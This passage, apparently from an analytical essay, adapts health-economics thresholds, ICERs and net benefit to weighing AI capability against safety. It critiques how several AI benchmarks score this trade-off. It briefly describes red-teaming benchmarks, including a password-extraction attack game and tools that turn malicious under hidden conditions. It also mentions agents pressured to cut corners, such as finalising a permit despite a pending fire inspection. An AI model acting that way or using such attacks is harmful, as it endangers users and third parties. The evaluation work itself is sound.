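Feng and colleagues set the rate to 0 if an agent carries out no actions, so an agent that does nothing gets a perfect score. They also report harmful actions as a share of all steps, and the idle agent scores 0 on that too. Its inaction would show in their execution rate, the share of proposed actions that the agent carries out, which would be 0%. They warn that an agent can easily achieve a near-zero harm rate by not acting.

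The published conditional rates don't fit this formula. Dividing by the actions carried out instead of all steps can only raise the rate, yet GPT-5's conditional rate is 0.34%, lower than its 0.40% rate over all steps. With its published execution rate of 37.5%, the formula would give 1.07%. The paper also calls the measure a "macro" harm rate, so it may be an average over tasks.

It would be better to call the rate undefined when an agent takes no actions, and to always publish the number of actions. A rate of zero based on a few actions is also weak evidence. An agent that takes ten actions without harm could still have a true harm rate of up to 26% (the 95% upper limit). After 1,000 harmless actions, the limit falls to 0.3%.

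## Where an acceptable rate of exchange comes from

A buyer should choose Claude Sonnet 4.6 over GLM-5.1 if λ is above 0.59. The benchmark results can't determine λ, so someone has to supply it from outside the evaluation, and health economists disagree about where it should come from.

### Two meanings of the threshold

In health, λ can mean the most that people would pay for a QALY, or the amount that a health service already spends elsewhere to produce one. The Office of Health Economics (OHE, 2020) calls these the demand-side and supply-side thresholds. The health budget is flexible, at least in theory, under a demand-side threshold, but under a supply-side threshold it is fixed, so money for a new treatment comes from other patients' care.

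The two can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose people would pay £50,000 for a QALY, the health service can produce one for £15,000 by expanding existing care, and a new drug costs £30,000 per QALY. The drug passes the demand-side test, but if the budget is fixed, each £30,000 spent on it gains one QALY and gives up the two that existing care would have produced. People's willingness to pay £50,000 is a good reason to raise the budget, but it doesn't justify buying the drug with the current one.

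Culyer (2015), in *Cost-effectiveness thresholds in health care*, explains the supply-side threshold with a bookshelf. Each book is a treatment, its height is the health it brings per pound, and its thickness is the cost of providing it. The health service buys the books in order from tallest to shortest until the money runs out, and the last book it buys sets the threshold. With a smaller budget it stops at a taller book, so λ, the cost per unit of health, is lower. This is the same idea as Weinstein and Zeckhauser's critical ratio.

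No real health service has bought its treatments in this order. Real services already fund some poor-value treatments, and a new treatment will sometimes displace one of them. The service then loses less health per pound, so λ is higher than in the ideal case. Culyer generally prefers this more realistic threshold for decisions about an established health service.

Some thresholds have neither basis. The World Health Organization (WHO) used to describe a treatment as cost-effective if it produced a unit of health for less than three times a country's GDP per person. *Use and Misuse of Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Thresholds in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* found that neither the WHO nor any of the analyses it reviewed had given a clear rationale for the WHO's range of one to three times GDP per person. These thresholds can be far higher than those based on what a country's health spending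 achieves. For Tanzania, Culyer puts the upper WHO figure at $7,300 and cites a plausible range of $45 to $912 for a threshold based on spending.

### What a QALY costs the English health service

The best-known supply-side estimate comes from Claxton, Martin and colleagues (2015), in *Methods for the estimation of the National Institute for Health and Care*. They used data from primary care trusts, the local bodies that then held budgets within England's National Health Service (NHS). Their method has three main steps:

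1. Estimate how much a trust's spending on each of 23 categories of care changes when its total budget changes.
2. Estimate how deaths change with spending in each category, allowing for the fact that areas with higher mortality receive more money.
3. Convert the deaths avoided into life-years and then into QALYs, and add an estimate for care that improves quality of life without preventing deaths.

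Claxton and colleagues estimated a figure of £12,936 per QALY, based on spending in 2008. They put the probability that the true figure was below £20,000 at 89%, and below £30,000 at 97%.

The usual upper limit for new medicines at the time was £30,000 per QALY. Medical Xpress (2015), a science news site, reported that if a drug at that limit added £10 million a year to NHS costs, patients who took it would gain 333 QALYs and other patients would lose 773.

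Barnsley, Towse and colleagues (2013), in *Critique of CHE Research Paper 81*, examined an earlier version of the work, which had the same central estimate. They worked at OHE, which receives money from the drug industry's trade association, though not for this critique. They agree that opportunity cost is the right basis for a threshold, but think the estimate is too uncertain to use and probably too low.

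One of their objections is that the data compare different trusts at a single point in time. A trust that loses 5% of its budget may not cut the same services that a permanently poorer trust goes without. Another is that Claxton and colleagues had little direct evidence on quality of life and assumed that spending reduces the burden of living with a disease by the same proportion as the burden of dying early from it. If trusts concentrate on preventing deaths, which are easier to count, this assumption overstates the health they produce and understates the cost of a QALY.

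The estimate also depends heavily on how Claxton and colleagues handled money their model couldn't trace. The model accounted for 72% of a change in the total budget. In an earlier draft, they assigned the other 28% to types of care that don't reduce mortality, and their estimate was £18,317 per QALY, 42% higher than the final one.

Claxton and colleagues think their figure is more likely to be too high, partly because spending has a larger effect on health where trusts are short of money. The dispute matters less for a drug that costs £30,000 per QALY. Even at £18,317 per QALY, £10 million spent on existing services would produce 546 QALYs, compared with 333 from the drug. The drug would break even only if existing services also cost £30,000 per QALY, which would require a much larger error than the critics claim.

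Slides published by GÖG (2026), Austria's public health institute, give a later figure of about £15,000 per QALY.

### NICE's range and the 2026 increase

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new medicines the NHS in England must fund. It had no explicit threshold when it began work in 1999. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025), NICE adopted a range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY in 2004. The range reflected its committees' past decisions, and the department describes it as a pragmatic compromise between affordability and access. So NICE did not base the range on a survey of what people would pay or on an estimate of what other patients lose when the NHS funds a new medicine.

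In December 2025 the government announced that the range would rise to £25,000–£35,000, and NICE now applies the new range to medicines. The official reasons concern industry as much as health. NICE's chief executive, Samantha Roberts, said that the new thresholds "aim to support the life sciences sector and broader economy" (NICE, 2025). The Department of Health and Social Care links them to a deal with the United States on medicine prices, announced on the same day.

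NICE's duties concern health and social care, so it couldn't have raised the threshold for the sake of trade. Ministers therefore gave themselves the power to set it. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) defends this by arguing that the threshold is "a matter of public policy" for an elected government. Of 203 people and organisations who responded to the consultation, 76% opposed letting NICE skip consultation on changes that follow from a minister's instruction. Respondents commonly worried about political interference.

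NICE expects the increase to let it recommend three to five more medicines or new uses a year, on top of about 70. At the new upper limit of £35,000 per QALY, £10 million buys 286 QALYs, whereas the same money would produce 667 in existing services at £15,000 per QALY. Inflation had eroded the old range since 2004, which supports some increase, but only if the old range was right.

In July 2026, Cross, Claxton and Hill estimated in *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals* that the deal will cost the English NHS an extra £44.7 billion by the end of 2036 and lead to about 229,000 excess deaths. Those figures cover the whole deal, including a commitment to double the share of GDP spent on new medicines, so the higher threshold accounts for only part of them. The paper also assumes that the NHS budget doesn't grow to cover the cost.

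The industry's evidence concerns the patients who gain. In *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*, Marshall (2026) reports an estimate that the trade association published in November. This figure isn't directly comparable with the other side's, which is the number of deaths when money leaves other services. A full account would need both gains and losses in QALYs.

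### The silence of the lambda

Some economists object to thresholds altogether. Gafni and Birch (2006), in *Incremental cost-effectiveness ratios (ICERs)*, complain of a "silence of the lambda", by which they mean that people who use thresholds rarely justify the number. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The aim is to get the most health from the available resources.
2. A treatment that costs more takes resources from something else, so it adds to total health only if it does more good than whatever it replaces.
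3. An ICER below λ shows this only if λ reflects the health that other patients lose.
4. Nobody has shown that the thresholds in use do so.

They conclude that a threshold gives no useful information about whether a new programme uses resources efficiently. They argue that, in practice, thresholds have increased health spending without any evidence of more health overall. The same two economists wrote *The biggest bang for the buck or bigger bucks for the bang* in response to a call for thresholds of $200,000 or more per QALY. Supporters of the call thought that low thresholds were putting decision-makers off cost-effectiveness analysis.

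Donaldson, Currie and Mitton reach a similar conclusion by distinguishing two kinds of efficiency. A treatment is technically efficient if it achieves the same result for less money, or a better result for no more. Cost-effectiveness analysis can establish this, because it compares ways of treating the same patients within the same budget. When a treatment works better but costs more, someone has to decide whether the improvement is worth taking money from other patients. Donaldson and colleagues call this a question of allocative efficiency, and a trial can't settle it because it contains no data on the patients who would lose out.

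They therefore want researchers to stop recommending for or against treatments that cost more and work better. They want researchers instead to estimate the total extra cost and draw up a balance sheet comparing resources with benefits to health and wellbeing.

Claxton's work is the most direct reply because it challenges the fourth premise by estimating what other patients lose, at least on average and for England. *Should the lambda (λ) remain silent* also holds that λ should reflect the opportunity cost of funding decisions. On this view, the critics have shown what is wrong with setting the threshold by convention, and the remedy is to base it on opportunity cost instead.

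Another reply, made in *Incorporating affordability concerns within cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment*, is that threshold rules are a workable approximation. To find the ideal mix of treatments, a health service would need far more information than it has, and it would have to start and stop funding services constantly. The accuracy of the approximation depends on much the same conditions as ranking by ratio. Culyer adds that people also die when there is no threshold, because a treatment can then displace better care simply by being effective.

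Both replies concede part of the critique. A national average may be a poor guide to what a particular hospital will cut, and *Supply-side thresholds and evidence-based policy* warns against treating a threshold as identical to opportunity cost. Very expensive programmes are a further problem, because the first £10 million of cuts to pay for them might fall on services that do little good, but £1 billion of cuts will reach services that do much more. Howdon and Lomas argue in *Non-marginal budgetary impacts in HTA* that a single threshold is inappropriate for such programmes, and that it may be best to treat only some patients.

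The critics are right that an unexplained λ proves nothing, and the recent increase in England fits their prediction of higher spending. Their stronger claim, that thresholds are useless, is less convincing, because NICE can't trace the consequences of every medicine it recommends, and an average with a wide margin of error is better than assuming that nobody loses.

### Buying and selling safety

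The decisions so far have been about paying more for better health. The opposite decision, in the lower left quadrant of the plane, is whether to accept slightly worse health in return for a saving. The usual rule applies the same λ to both, so if a QALY is worth buying for £20,000, it is worth giving up for any saving over £20,000.

People don't behave this way. They usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. O'Brien, Gertsen and colleagues (2002), in *Is there a kink in consumers' threshold value for cost‐effectiveness in health*, collected published studies that measured both amounts for the same benefit:

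| Type of study | Number of studies | Amount demanded ÷ amount people would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 7 | 3.2 to 89.4 |
| Health care | 2 | 1.9 to 6.4 |
| Safety | 4 | 1.1 to 3.6 |
| Experimental | 7 | 1.3 to 2.6 |

The ratio was above 1 in every study. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that society's threshold might reflect this, with a QALY's selling price higher than its buying price. On the cost-effectiveness plane, the threshold line would then bend at the origin and be steeper in the lower left quadrant.

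An AI developer can increase safety by adding a safeguard that reduces capability, or regain capability by removing one. Suppose users would give up at most 0.5 points of task completion to avoid one point of unsafe episodes, but would want at least 1 point of completion to accept one more. Users of GLM-5.1 would keep it, because switching to Sonnet loses 0.59 points of completion for each point of unsafe episodes avoided. Users of Sonnet would also keep their model, because switching to GLM-5.1 gains only 0.59 points for each point added. The same people with the same information would therefore use different models depending on where they started. This violates Obenchain's condition that swapping the option and the comparator must reverse the preference.

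It is debatable whether a health service should copy this asymmetry. If the NHS accepts a treatment that saves £30,000 for each QALY lost, and other services can produce a QALY for £15,000, it can use the saving to gain two QALYs. Refusing the saving because losses feel worse than gains would leave patients in worse health overall. That argument is weaker for AI, because the task completion that a developer recovers by removing a safeguard doesn't make anything else safer.

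Developers also have a reason that doesn't depend on psychology to demand more capability for accepting a unit of harm than they would give up to avoid one. Anyone who wants to recover capability should start by relaxing the safeguard that sacrifices the most capability per unit of harm avoided. In Sigdel and Baral's guardrail tests, going back from P4 to P3 recovers 0.79 points of task success for each extra point of unsafe calls let through, while going from P3 to P0 recovers only 0.37. A developer using P4 should therefore reject any other relaxation that recovers, say, 0.5 points per point of harm, because going back to P3 recovers the same capability with less harm.

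### No budget to divide

Health care has a supply-side threshold because someone fixes the budget. Parliament gives the NHS a sum of money, and the other uses of that money determine what a QALY costs. No authority gives an AI developer a fixed allowance of harm, or of lost capability, to divide among its products.

A developer could limit how much task success it is willing to lose. With a limit of 0.25 in the guardrail data, it could choose P3 but not P4, which would imply a λ between 0.37 and 0.79 if it had to choose a single policy. But the developer would then have to justify the limit instead of λ. Inferring λ from a developer's past choices, which is roughly how NICE arrived at its 2004 range, also leaves open what λ should be. Past choices can show whether a developer is consistent, but not whether it has been giving safety enough weight.

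Another problem is that task completion and unsafe episodes have no common unit. Claxton's comparison has QALYs on both sides, 333 gained and 773 lost, so nobody has to decide what a QALY is worth in money.

The people who gain from a more capable model often aren't the people it harms. When an agent finalises a building permit despite a pending fire inspection, the applicant gets the permit sooner and the future occupants bear the risk. A health service's decision to fund a new drug also has winners and losers, but they are all patients of the same service and any of them might need the drug one day, whereas the building's occupants may never use the agent.

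This affects which of O'Brien's two prices is relevant. The applicant might pay a little for a more careful agent. The occupants already expect a building to pass its inspections, so the question for them is how much they would want in return for accepting a greater risk of fire. The evidence suggests that this amount will be higher. They also get none of the time that the applicant saves.

### Cut-offs in AI evaluations

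AI evaluators have stated some cut-offs, but these are mostly limits on a single score. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a post from the research organisation FAR.AI, used two to show why companies should test both what a model knows and what it will agree to do. One was 60% accuracy on a test of potentially dangerous chemistry knowledge. The other was 20% compliance with dangerous requests based on the same material. They applied them to four models from 2024:

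| Model | Accuracy | Compliance | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | Serious concern |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% | Appears safe if OpenAI controls access |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% | Lower risk, perhaps even with broader access |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% | Lower risk, perhaps even with broader access |

Bowen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary and the exercise a proof of concept, so it would be unfair to criticise them for not deriving the numbers. Their results still show how much an arbitrary cut-off can matter. Any compliance limit between 15% and 50% would sort these models in the same way, but lowering the accuracy limit from 60% to 50% would put Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same group as o1 and remove the case for broader access.

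These two limits don't form an exchange rate either. Both scores concern danger, not useful work, so they can't show how much usefulness is worth giving up for a safer model.

Uplift trials, which compare people's performance with and without AI, have a different kind of cut-off. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that such trials should be large enough to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and give an uplift ratio of 5 as an example. Anthropic's result for Claude Opus 4 was 2.5, half the ratio in that example.

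Vaccaro and colleagues reasonably argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, and they ask for a 95% chance of detecting an effect of the chosen size. But a trial just large enough to detect a fivefold increase could easily miss a doubling.

A cut-off for the ratio would be easier to defend if it started from the amount of extra harm that is tolerable:

extra successes = number of attempts × success rate without AI × (uplift ratio − 1)

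Suppose, purely for illustration, that the most anyone would tolerate is 10 extra successes per 1,000 attempts. The highest acceptable ratio then depends on the success rate without AI:

| Success rate without AI | Highest acceptable ratio |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11 |
| 1% | 2 |
| 10% | 1.1 |

So a fixed cut-off of 5 is too strict for the first case and much too lax for the other two. The calculation also needs estimates of how many people would try and how much damage each success would do, which are far harder to obtain than the ratio. For the worst harms, some people would not tolerate any number above zero.

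### Surveys, regulators and deployers

A benchmark's λ could come from a survey of the public, a regulator or the organisation that uses the model.

The main advantage of a survey is that it can include the people who bear the harm. But few people could say how many points on an instruction-following test they would give up for a point on StrongReject, so the questions would have to describe real events, such as how many delayed permits are worth accepting to prevent one permit that hides a missing fire inspection. The answers would also depend on whether the survey asked what people would give up to gain safety or what they would accept in return for losing it. In the studies of health care and safety that O'Brien and colleagues reviewed, that choice alone changed the answer by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4.

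Health agencies use surveys more narrowly, to learn how good or bad people think different states of health are. NICE plans to use a new set of quality-of-life values based on answers from thousands of members of the public. These values determine how many QALYs a treatment brings, while ministers decide how much to pay for each one. AI evaluators could also survey people about how bad they think different harms are, and let someone else set the exchange rate between harm and capability.

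A regulator could set that rate on behalf of people who never chose to use the model, and voters could hold the government responsible for it. England's experience shows the risks, since the range stayed the same for more than 20 years and then rose partly because of a trade deal. An AI regulator could come under similar pressure from an industry that wants a low λ.

A regulator would also have to decide what the rate applies to. NICE can use one standard range for most medicines because it measures all their benefits in QALYs, though it allows £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for treatments of ultra-rare diseases. A point of harm means something different on every AI benchmark, so a single official λ for all of them would make no sense. The regulator could instead put a value on specific real-world incidents, such as a leak of one person's medical records. Evaluators would then have to estimate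 how many such incidents a point on their benchmark represents.

An organisation that deploys a model can often work out λ from its own costs, as in Lijo's calculation of the time an AI tool saves per extra error. Suppose a completed task is worth $20 to a firm and an unsafe episode costs it $10 to fix. Avoiding one unsafe episode is then worth half a completed task, so λ is 0.5 and the firm should choose GLM-5.1. Over 1,000 tasks, choosing Sonnet instead would save the firm $1,520 on unsafe episodes but lose it $1,780 in completed work. This assumes that the firm's tasks resemble the benchmark's, where somebody pressures the agent to cut corners in every episode.

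For harms that fall on the firm itself, this is the best of the three methods, because the firm knows its own costs and can update them. But the firm has no reason to count costs to anyone else. If each unsafe episode also does $200 of damage to outsiders, the full cost is $210, λ is 10.5, and Sonnet is clearly the better choice. The firm would still pick GLM-5.1 unless the law made it pay for that damage.

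## Net benefit and the exchange rates inside other scores

Once somebody has chosen λ, there is no need to divide. An option is worth adopting if the capability it loses is less than λ times the harm it avoids. Moving both terms to the same side gives a subtraction:

net benefit = λ × harm avoided − capability lost

A positive result means the option is worth adopting over the comparator. In Sigdel and Baral's guardrail tests, the P3 policy blocked 59.7% of unsafe calls and lowered task success by 22.3 points. At λ = 0.5, its net benefit over no enforcement is 0.5 × 59.7 − 22.3, or about 7.6 points of task success.

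Stinnett and Mullahy (1998), in *Net Health Benefits*, turned the proposal in their *JAMA* letter into a full framework. They measured the result in health instead of money:

net health benefit = extra health − extra cost ÷ λ

This is the money version divided by λ, so at any λ the two versions have the same sign and rank options in the same order. The health version makes the loss to other patients easier to see. Spending £10 million at NICE's new upper limit gains 286 QALYs. If other patients lose 667, the net health benefit is −381 QALYs.

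### All four quadrants

When harm avoided is positive, dividing the inequality by it gives back the ICER rule, so the two methods reach the same decision. Net benefit also works when harm avoided is zero or negative, where the ICER rule fails. The four options below have only two ratios between them:

| Option | Ratio | Net benefit at λ = 1 | Net benefit at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 10, avoids 5 | −2 | 15 | 25 |
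| Loses 10, adds 5 | −2 | −15 | −25 |
| Loses 10, avoids 5 | 2 | −5 | 5 |
| Gains 10, adds 5 | 2 | 5 | −5 |

Two options with the same ratio can have net benefits with opposite signs. *Aligning opportunity cost and net benefit criteria* points out that the size of the net benefit also shows how far one option dominates another, which the label "dominant" doesn't.

Net benefit also repairs the ranking of Jia and colleagues' models. With Qwen3.6-Plus as the comparator, the results are:

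| Model | Net benefit at λ = 0.5 | Net benefit at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 44.9 | 64.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.6 | 71.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8 | 66.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 0.9 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 | −39.6 | −58.1 |

Llama 3.3 came second when lower ratios counted as better, but it is now last. A different comparator would subtract the same number from every row, so the order would not change.

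A developer with several options can pick the one with the highest net benefit without first working out the frontier. At λ = 0.5, P4 has a net benefit of about 5.2 points over no enforcement, compared with 7.6 for P3. Moving from P3 to P4 would therefore reduce the net benefit by 2.4 points.

The order of averaging doesn't matter either, because the mean net benefit across tasks equals the net benefit of the mean scores. Net benefit also avoids the instability that small denominators cause in ratios. For the filter that loses 0.1 points of success, a change in harm avoided from 0.01 to −0.01 points moves the ratio from 10 to −10, but moves net benefit at λ = 0.5 only from −0.095 to −0.105.

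### Intervals and acceptability curves

For a fixed λ, net benefit is a weighted difference between two averages, so it has an ordinary variance:

variance = λ² × var(harm avoided) + var(capability lost) − 2λ × cov(harm avoided, capability lost)

With enough data, net benefit is roughly normally distributed, so a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. At a λ of C$100,000 per life-year, the defibrillator's 0.23 extra years are worth C$23,000 and cost C$49,115, so the net benefit is −C$26,115 per patient. If cost and survival are uncorrelated, the published figures give an interval from about −C$61,000 to C$9,000. This is far easier to read than a ratio interval that passes through infinity.

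However, the two intervals contain the same information. Briggs and colleagues explain that Fieller's limits are the values of λ at which the net-benefit interval touches zero. If the data are too weak for Fieller's method to give any limits, the net-benefit interval includes zero at every λ.

An acceptability curve shows how the decision depends on λ. It plots the probability that net benefit is positive at each value of λ. The table gives some points on the curve for replacing GLM-5.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, again treating episodes as independent and the two scores as unrelated:

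| λ | Net benefit of Sonnet over GLM-5.1 (points) | Probability that it is positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8.9 | 3% |
| 0.25 | −5.1 | 14% |
| 0.5 | −1.3 | 39% |
| 0.59 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 6.3 | 88% |
| 2 | 21.4 | Over 99% |

At λ = 0 only capability counts, so the curve's value there, 3%, is the probability that Sonnet completes more tasks than GLM-5.1. As λ grows, the curve approaches the probability that Sonnet is safer, which is almost 100%. The defibrillator's curve is about 7% at C$100,000 per life-year and crosses 50% at C$213,543, but it never rises above 90%, because the device has a 10% chance of not extending life at all.

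Briggs and colleagues prefer these curves to other summaries because they show how likely a treatment is to be worth its cost, which is what a decision-maker wants to know. Strictly speaking, that reading is Bayesian. In frequentist statistics, each point on the curve comes from a p-value for net benefit, and a p-value isn't the probability that a treatment is worthwhile.

More data will make the curve steeper but won't help a developer whose λ is very close to the true ratio. If a point of harm avoided is worth 0.59 points of completion to the developer, and that is also the true trade-off between the two models, the models are equally good and running more episodes won't identify a better one.

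Bilcke and Beutels warn against choosing the option with the highest probability of being cost-effective, an error that persists in practice. Suppose a new setting has a 60% chance of a net benefit of 1 point and a 40% chance of −10. The setting would probably be an improvement, but its expected net benefit is −3.4 points, so the developer should reject it. Rare, severe AI accidents can produce this kind of lopsided distribution.

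### Should economists abandon the ICER?

Two decades after Stinnett and Mullahy's article, many health agencies still relied on ICERs. Paulden argued in his editorial *Why it's time to abandon the ICER* (2020) that they didn't need to, because net benefit could serve the same purpose. Other health economists accept most of the advantages of net benefit but would keep using the ICER as well.

Paulden's best argument concerns ranking. Paulden (2014), in *Rethinking the methods of cost-effectiveness analysis*, gives an example with three treatment strategies. The last column applies the C$50,000 per QALY that his slides give as the usual Canadian limit:

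| Strategy | Cost | QALYs | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10,000 | 1 | $40,000 |
| B | $11,000 | 101 | $5,039,000 |
| C | $11,001 | 100.9 | $5,033,999 |

B dominates C, so an ordinary ICER table would give figures for A and B and mark C as dominated. But C is almost as good as B and far better than A, and someone who can't use B, perhaps because a patient is allergic to it, needs to know that. Defenders of the ICER concede this.

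They consider negative ratios a less serious problem. Economists already replace these with "dominant" or "dominated", so a careful reader will never see one. In the lower left quadrant, where a treatment saves money and loses health, analysts can avoid confusion by always attaching the ratio to the more effective option. Calculating ICERs also adds little to the work of a typical study. These replies are fair, but they depend on analysts following conventions that net benefit doesn't need.

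*Calculating and Interpreting ICERs and Net Benefit* also covers judging whether a change in assumptions makes a strategy more or less cost-effective. A ratio can mislead here too, because if a new assumption halves both the harm avoided and the capability lost, the ratio stays the same but the net benefit halves.

*Advancing the methods of cost-effectiveness analysis*, an earlier conference abstract, proposes a modified net benefit that accounts for equity between patients as well as efficiency, and proposes dropping both thresholds and ICERs. But analysts can also give some patients' QALYs extra weight before calculating an ICER, so equity isn't a reason to prefer net benefit.

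The case for the ICER is strongest when readers disagree about λ. An analyst can calculate the ratio without choosing a threshold, and readers can compare it with their own thresholds. A net benefit calculated at $200,000 per QALY may impress a reader who doesn't notice how generous that threshold is. The analyst can publish net benefits at several thresholds, but may leave out the one a reader wants.

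Each measure can also be misread. *Real-World Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* uses a hypothetical treatment that costs $7,980 more and adds about eight days of life, for an ICER of $348,024 per year of life. A hurried reader might wrongly conclude that the treatment costs $348,024 or adds a year of life. If a year of life is valued at $100,000, the treatment's net benefit is about −$5,700, which is closer to the scale of the actual decision.

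In *Interpreting small differences in health utilities and incremental QALYS*, a report for NICE, Pollard, Latimer and colleagues (2026) discuss treatments such as digital mental health tools, which often differ from their comparators by less than 0.01 QALYs. With differences this small, slight changes in other assumptions can change the ICER dramatically. They suggest that analysts consider presenting net benefits, which are more stable, but the experts they consulted feared that committees used to ICERs would misunderstand net benefits.

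The ICER is therefore worth keeping only to show the value of λ at which the choice between two options changes. For Sonnet and GLM-5.1, that value is 0.59. Net benefit is the better measure for ranking several models or for handling differences that might be zero.

### Decision curves in medicine

Medical researchers also use net benefit to evaluate classifiers, such as a model that predicts which patients have cancer. The statisticians Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced this method, decision curve analysis, in 2006. It starts with the threshold probability, the lowest risk of disease at which a doctor or patient would choose treatment or a further test. If that probability is p, then

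net benefit = true positives ÷ n − (false positives ÷ n) × p ÷ (1 − p)

where n is the number of patients. A doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the risk of cancer is at least 10% is willing to do nine unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer. Each false positive therefore counts as 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or one-ninth, of a true positive.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and at the 10% threshold a model flags 80 of them along with 270 healthy people. Its net benefit is 0.08 − 0.27 ÷ 9 = 0.05. That is as good as finding 50 cancers per 1,000 patients with no unnecessary biopsies. Biopsying everyone would have a net benefit of 0.1 − 0.9 ÷ 9 = 0, the same as biopsying nobody.

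A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold probability, with "treat everyone" and "treat nobody" as comparators. It shows the size of the net benefit, whereas an acceptability curve shows the probability that the net benefit is positive. The model's behaviour also changes along the decision curve, because it flags fewer patients at higher thresholds. Guidance published in 2025 by Van Calster and colleagues on evaluating predictive AI for medical decisions recommends that researchers report net benefit with a decision curve, among other measures.

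The same calculation applies to filters that decide whether to refuse a request. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, attaching a blank image made Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuse about 280 more harmless requests for each harmful answer prevented, assuming one request in a hundred is harmful. That is worthwhile only for a developer whose threshold probability is below 1 in 281, meaning they would refuse a request with a 0.4% chance of being harmful.

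### AI scores with a constant exchange rate

Some AI researchers already use a form of net benefit, though not by that name. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, studied defences with an online game in which players try to make a language model reveal a password. They collected 279,000 attacks. Their score for a defence is a weighted average:

developer utility = (1 − w) × security + w × usefulness

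Security is the share of attackers who never succeed, however many attempts they make in a session. Usefulness is the share of legitimate users who complete a session without the defence blocking anything. Pfister and colleagues call the weight λ, but it is written here as w because it is a share between 0 and 1.

Dividing developer utility by w shows that one point of security is worth (1 − w) ÷ w points of usefulness. At a weight of 0.5, a point of each is worth the same, and at 0.2, a point of security is worth four points of usefulness. Developer utility therefore ranks defences in the same order as net benefit with λ = (1 − w) ÷ w. Pfister and colleagues define the score for every possible weight and leave the choice to the developer.

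That choice has to account for how common attacks are. Suppose stopping one attacker is worth blocking 50 user sessions, and 1% of sessions are attacks. In 10,000 sessions, one percentage point of security is one attacker, worth 50 user sessions, and one percentage point of usefulness is 99 user sessions. The exchange rate is then 50 ÷ 99, or about 0.5, so w should be about 0.66. A developer who considered only how bad an attack is, and not how rare attacks are, might have put nearly all the weight on security.

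The measure of usefulness also misses some of what users lose. Pfister and colleagues found that a defence built into the model's instructions can make its answers worse without blocking any of them. They suggest other measures for such cases, including how much shorter the answers become.

GuardedJoint, the score in *Trust No Tool*, uses a fixed exchange rate. The benchmark tests defences against tools that behave normally at first and turn malicious under hidden conditions. A defence must decide whether to let the agent's final tool call go ahead. It can make two errors: accepting a malicious call or rejecting a normal one. The score takes the average percentage of correct decisions on the two kinds of call, then subtracts a penalty for each error:

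GuardedJoint = average correct − ρ × malicious accepted − normal rejected

with any negative result set to zero. The paper describes ρ as the relative cost of accepting a malicious call and sets it to 1.5. That sounds as though one such error counts for 1.5 rejections of normal calls, but the average already includes both errors. Each point of either error lowers the average by half a point, so the full formula before the cut-off is

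100 − (ρ + 0.5) × malicious accepted − 1.5 × normal rejected

At ρ = 1.5, the coefficients are 2 and 1.5, so the exchange rate is 2 ÷ 1.5 = 4/3. A rate of 1.5 would require ρ = 1.75. The paper varies ρ from 0.5 to 3.0 and finds that its main ranking holds, but that range covers exchange rates only from 0.67 to 2.33.

As with developer utility, these rates are per point, not per call, so a rate that looks mild on a balanced benchmark can be quite strict in practice. If 1% of real calls were malicious, the rate of 4/3 would make one accepted malicious call as bad as 132 rejected normal ones.

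The cut-off at zero causes a separate problem. Seven methods tie at 0.0 in the main results, but the paper also publishes their error rates, from which we can calculate what they would have scored without it:

| Method | Malicious accepted | Normal rejected | Published score | Score without the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 43.8% | 36.3% | 0.0 | −42 |
| Rejecting every call | 0% | 100% | – | −50 |
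| GPT-5.4 judge (full transcript) | 22.2% | 80.4% | 0.0 | −65 |
| GPT-5.4 judge (extracted features) | 25.2% | 80.9% | 0.0 | −72 |
| Keyword rules | 93.3% | 1.5% | 0.0 | −89 |
| ToolShield, GuardAgent and LLM-as-Judge | 100% | 0% | 0.0 | −100 |

At this exchange rate, both GPT-5.4 judges are worse than rejecting every call, and three of the methods are no better than having no defence. The published zeros would not help a developer choose among the seven or see whether a weak method was improving.

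The cut-off at zero probably also inflates some of the positive scores. The paper averages each method's scores on five separate parts of the data, and a negative score on any part is counted as zero. One version of the paper's own defence, built on Meta's CWM-32B, has a published score of 39.0, but calculating the score from its overall error rates gives 29.0. For the more consistent Llama-3.1-8B version, both figures are 62.6. The cut-off therefore favours unreliable methods, which a safety measure should not do.

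### Exchange rates that change with the model

Developer utility and GuardedJoint (above its cut-off) at least value each point equally. Many other scores don't. For any score that combines capability a with safety b, the exchange rate is the effect of a small rise in b divided by the effect of an equally small rise in a. The harmonic mean, for instance, is 2ab ÷ (a + b). Differentiating it gives

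- effect of a small rise in a: 2b² ÷ (a + b)²
- effect of a small rise in b: 2a² ÷ (a + b)²

Dividing the second by the first gives (a ÷ b)². If a is 0.9 and b is 0.3, a point of b is worth nine points of a.

The same method works for other scores. The last two columns of the table apply them to models from Jia and colleagues' tests, where a is the completion rate and b is the share of episodes without unsafe behaviour:

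| Score | Points of a that one point of b is worth | a = 0.9, b = 0.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Product, a × b | a ÷ b | 3 | 0.54 | 2.3 |
| Harmonic mean | (a ÷ b)² | 9 | 0.29 | 5.4 |
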